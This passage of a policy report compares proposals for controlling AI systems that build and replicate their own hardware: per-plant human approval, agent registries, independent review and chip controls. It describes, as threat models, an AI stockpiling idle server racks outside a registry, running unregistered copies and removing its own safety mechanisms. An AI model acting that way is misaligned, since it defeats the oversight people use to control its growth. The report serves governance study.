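| Registration | A new AI agent | The organisation using the agent, and a registry | (c) and (d) |
| Independent review | Plans for a highly autonomous system that may be hard to control | A body outside the industry | All four, through a review of the whole system |
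| Control of chips | A sale of advanced chips | Chip suppliers and governments | (b), (c) and (d) |

The proposals could work together, since they apply at different times. A reviewer would look at the plans for the workshop, a chip supplier would see the workshop's orders, and a registry would record a new agent only when a person or an AI created it.

### Approval for each new unit or plant

Human approval is the simplest of the four proposals, and the Beijing statement on red lines already calls for it when an AI copies itself. The main objection is that people are too slow. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents replicate at machine speed, leaving no time for a person to decide each case.

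That is a good objection for software, but equipment takes much longer to make. Consider again the workshops that double in number every 26 weeks, each adding one rack and 100 instances a week. In the last half-year of a four-year period, there would be 128 workshops. The number of approvals would depend heavily on what needed approving:

| What needs approval | Approvals per week |
|---|---|
| Each new instance | 12,800 |
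| Each new rack | 128 |
| Each new workshop | About 5 |

Approving factories seems the most practical version, because a small office could properly examine five applications a week but nobody could carefully consider 12,800 requests. Factory approval alone would miss (b) and (c), but a permit could cover them by limiting how many racks the factory may make and what the racks may run.

Zhang and colleagues argue that meaningful human control requires not only enough time but also a person who understands the system's abilities and limits, receives usable information and has the authority to intervene. An owner might spend a month considering the second workshop and still rely entirely on a summary by the AI that proposed it. An independent engineer could check the summary, which would be affordable at five applications a week.

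### Registration of each new agent

In their Autonomy Under Law Architecture, Blycha and colleagues propose a different answer to the speed problem. Each AI agent would have an entry in a register, linked to a person or company legally responsible for it. If the agent created another, the new agent would get its own entry under its creator's. A government could run the register or accredit someone else to run it.

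The responsible person would set a policy in advance on whether an agent may create others, for what purpose, how many, and on which machines they may run. The policy would also set spending limits and the duration of each new agent's authority. Withdrawing the first agent's authority would also withdraw the authority of every agent registered under it. Such a policy would limit how much one approval can cover, which the approval exceptions in the written bans do not.

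Blycha and colleagues also anticipate that a growing group of agents would refer more and more decisions to the same person. Their scheme sets a limit for the group as a whole, and further replication can stop until the person catches up. No agent may approve a request from an agent that it created, because the group that needs checking would then be making the decision. Under common law, an agent may not delegate its authority without permission from the person it acts for. This rule doesn't apply to AI agents, which are not agents in law, but Blycha and colleagues think its rationale may apply even more strongly when one AI agent creates another.

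New hardware doesn't trigger registration unless it comes with a new agent, which is the important limit for the workshop. The definition of an agent includes an AI in a physical device, so a robot with its own AI would need an entry. A replacement arm run by the existing controller presumably would not, and neither would an empty server. The register could list every agent correctly and still omit 104 idle racks ready to run more copies. The spending limits might reveal or prevent some of this buildup, since the AI would have to buy the processors.

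The main objection is that unregistered copies could run on computers outside the scheme. Blycha and colleagues accept that their scheme can't prevent this with models that anyone can download. They reply that banks, airlines and other organisations in the scheme would refuse to deal with an unregistered copy, which would limit what it could obtain. The owner of a registered agent could also be liable for any unregistered copies the agent made.

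This reply is fairly strong for a workshop that has to buy chips, metal and electricity. It becomes weaker as closure rises, because a fully self-sufficient workshop is not harmed when others refuse to trade with it. It also depends on most suppliers joining the scheme. Blycha and colleagues plan simulations to compare versions of the scheme, so for now the case is based on legal and technical reasoning rather than results.

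### Independent review before development

Besides its ban on self-replicating designs, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* has an oversight clause for highly autonomous AI systems "where controllability is not obvious". These systems would need a review before development, and independent overseers with "genuine authority to understand, prohibit, and override". The Declaration explicitly rejects industry self-regulation as a substitute, whereas the Foresight Institute wanted to begin with self-regulation.

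The system, rather than its products, triggers the clause, so reviewers could consider the pump and the idle servers as well as the second workshop. The clause probably matters most for (b), which the Declaration's separate ban may not cover.

The clause doesn't specify a reviewer or a test for when controllability is "not obvious", and developers may well consider their own systems obviously controllable. A review before development also can't examine machines that the workshop will design years later.

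The best reply to the timing problem is that the clause also requires oversight, which could continue after the review. Zhang and colleagues want something similar for robots, because a new model, a higher permitted speed or a different tool can undermine the evidence that a robot is safe. They want a record of who approved the change and which assumptions that person reconsidered. A workshop that made its own tools might change every week, so its overseers would have to decide which changes needed a new review. Replacing a pump with an identical one probably wouldn't need one.

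Wei's *AI Autonomous Governance Factory* (June 2026) proposes nearly the opposite arrangement, in which an AI would run a factory without human intervention and govern its own objectives, rules, boundaries and risks. One production line would make equipment for the factory, and another would mass-produce goods. Wei wants the AI to restrain itself as well as make decisions, which could prevent some mistakes. But if the AI's rules for expanding the factory were wrong, the same AI would be responsible for detecting the error. The proposal is conceptual and doesn't meet the Declaration's requirement for independent overseers.

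### Control of chips

Controlling chips would apply the vitamin design to a whole industry. The workshop can't make advanced processors, so a supplier could refuse to sell them, limit the quantity or ask what they are for. Chirikjian favours keeping this kind of dependence as a safety feature. Representative Khanna's proposed bill would regulate the advanced chips that AI laboratories use.

Jacobstein's comparison of nanotechnology with nuclear weapons suggests that controls on chips could work better than controls on nanotechnology. International limits on nuclear weapons have been partly effective, and the raw materials are not widely available, whereas mature nanotechnology could use carbon, which is easy to find. Advanced chips are closer to the nuclear case because very few companies can make them. Large purchases would also be conspicuous. If each rack held 72 graphics processors, like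 Nvidia's, the 128 workshops would need more than 9,200 a week.

Chips have many ordinary uses, and a supplier can't tell from an order what a server will run. Controls on chip sales strict enough to stop one workshop might burden many harmless customers, and they wouldn't affect chips the workshop already had. Suppliers also profit from large orders, so they have little reason to refuse one unless a government requires it.

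A limit on quantity would avoid some of these problems. The supplier wouldn't have to know what each server was for, and small customers could buy as before. The workshops could keep using their existing servers, but with a fixed supply, the number of racks would stop doubling. Better planning makes supplies last longer but can't replace a missing part. Zhang and colleagues say that a facility at a remote site in space may plan months of its own work and still depend on Earth for one critical component.

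Refusing to sell chips would work only while people controlled the supply. If a self-sufficient AI population ran its own chip plants, it would not need to buy them. Chip controls are therefore most useful early, when an AI system's workshop also looks least threatening and a refusal is hardest to justify.

### What robot safety standards cover

Factories must already follow safety rules for robots and other machinery. In a 2026 essay, Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson argue that existing rules treat safety as a mechanical problem and aim to prevent collisions forceful enough to cause injury. As a result, most robots whose work involves contact currently need fences or similar equipment.

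The essay also warns that robots with access to their own hardware might remove their safety mechanisms, and that robots could eventually build other robots, including copies of themselves. It doesn't explicitly connect this warning to its criticism of the standards, but a fence that keeps people away from a robot arm doesn't limit what the arm builds. A safety mechanism on the robot also offers less protection if the robot can rebuild itself without it.

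Alt and colleagues are founding a research organisation to work on these risks, so they have some interest in showing that existing rules are inadequate. Their description is also a little too narrow, since machinery rules cover hazards such as electric shock as well as collisions. But the wider survey by Zhang and colleagues supports their main point. It covers international standards for machinery hazards, safety controls and particular types of robot, along with European machinery law and the EU's AI Act, and describes no provision that deals with an AI making equipment for its own use.

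Zhang and colleagues also propose five risk levels of their own, which have no legal force. They place an industrial robot that works behind tested guards, with no people routinely present, at the second-lowest level. A fully automatic workshop might qualify for that level whatever it made, because there would be nobody inside to injure. An assessor could rate the workshop higher, since autonomy is also supposed to affect the rating. However, the examples give little guidance on how to rate a machine by what it builds.

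There appears to be no law or standard in force written specifically for manufacture by an AI for its own use. Some general rules would still apply:

- The EU's Machinery Directive treats a company that builds a machine for its own use as the manufacturer. The workshop's owner would have to assess the hazards of a new robot arm, but the directive excludes information technology equipment, such as servers.
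- The EU's AI Act treats most advanced uses of AI in robots as high-risk, according to Alt and colleagues. They add that good technical solutions don't yet exist for meeting its requirements on monitoring and oversight.
- New EU rules on product liability cover software and safety-related updates in products that enter service after December 9, 2026. They help decide who pays when a defective product causes harm, not whether an AI may build more equipment.

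In most countries, the second workshop would also need building permission and a large electricity connection. Under existing rules, officials deciding whether to approve it would normally consider matters such as fire safety, noise and grid capacity. A government that wanted human approval for AI-built plants could have officials also ask who controls the plant and what it may build. This check would miss extra servers installed in a building that already had permission.
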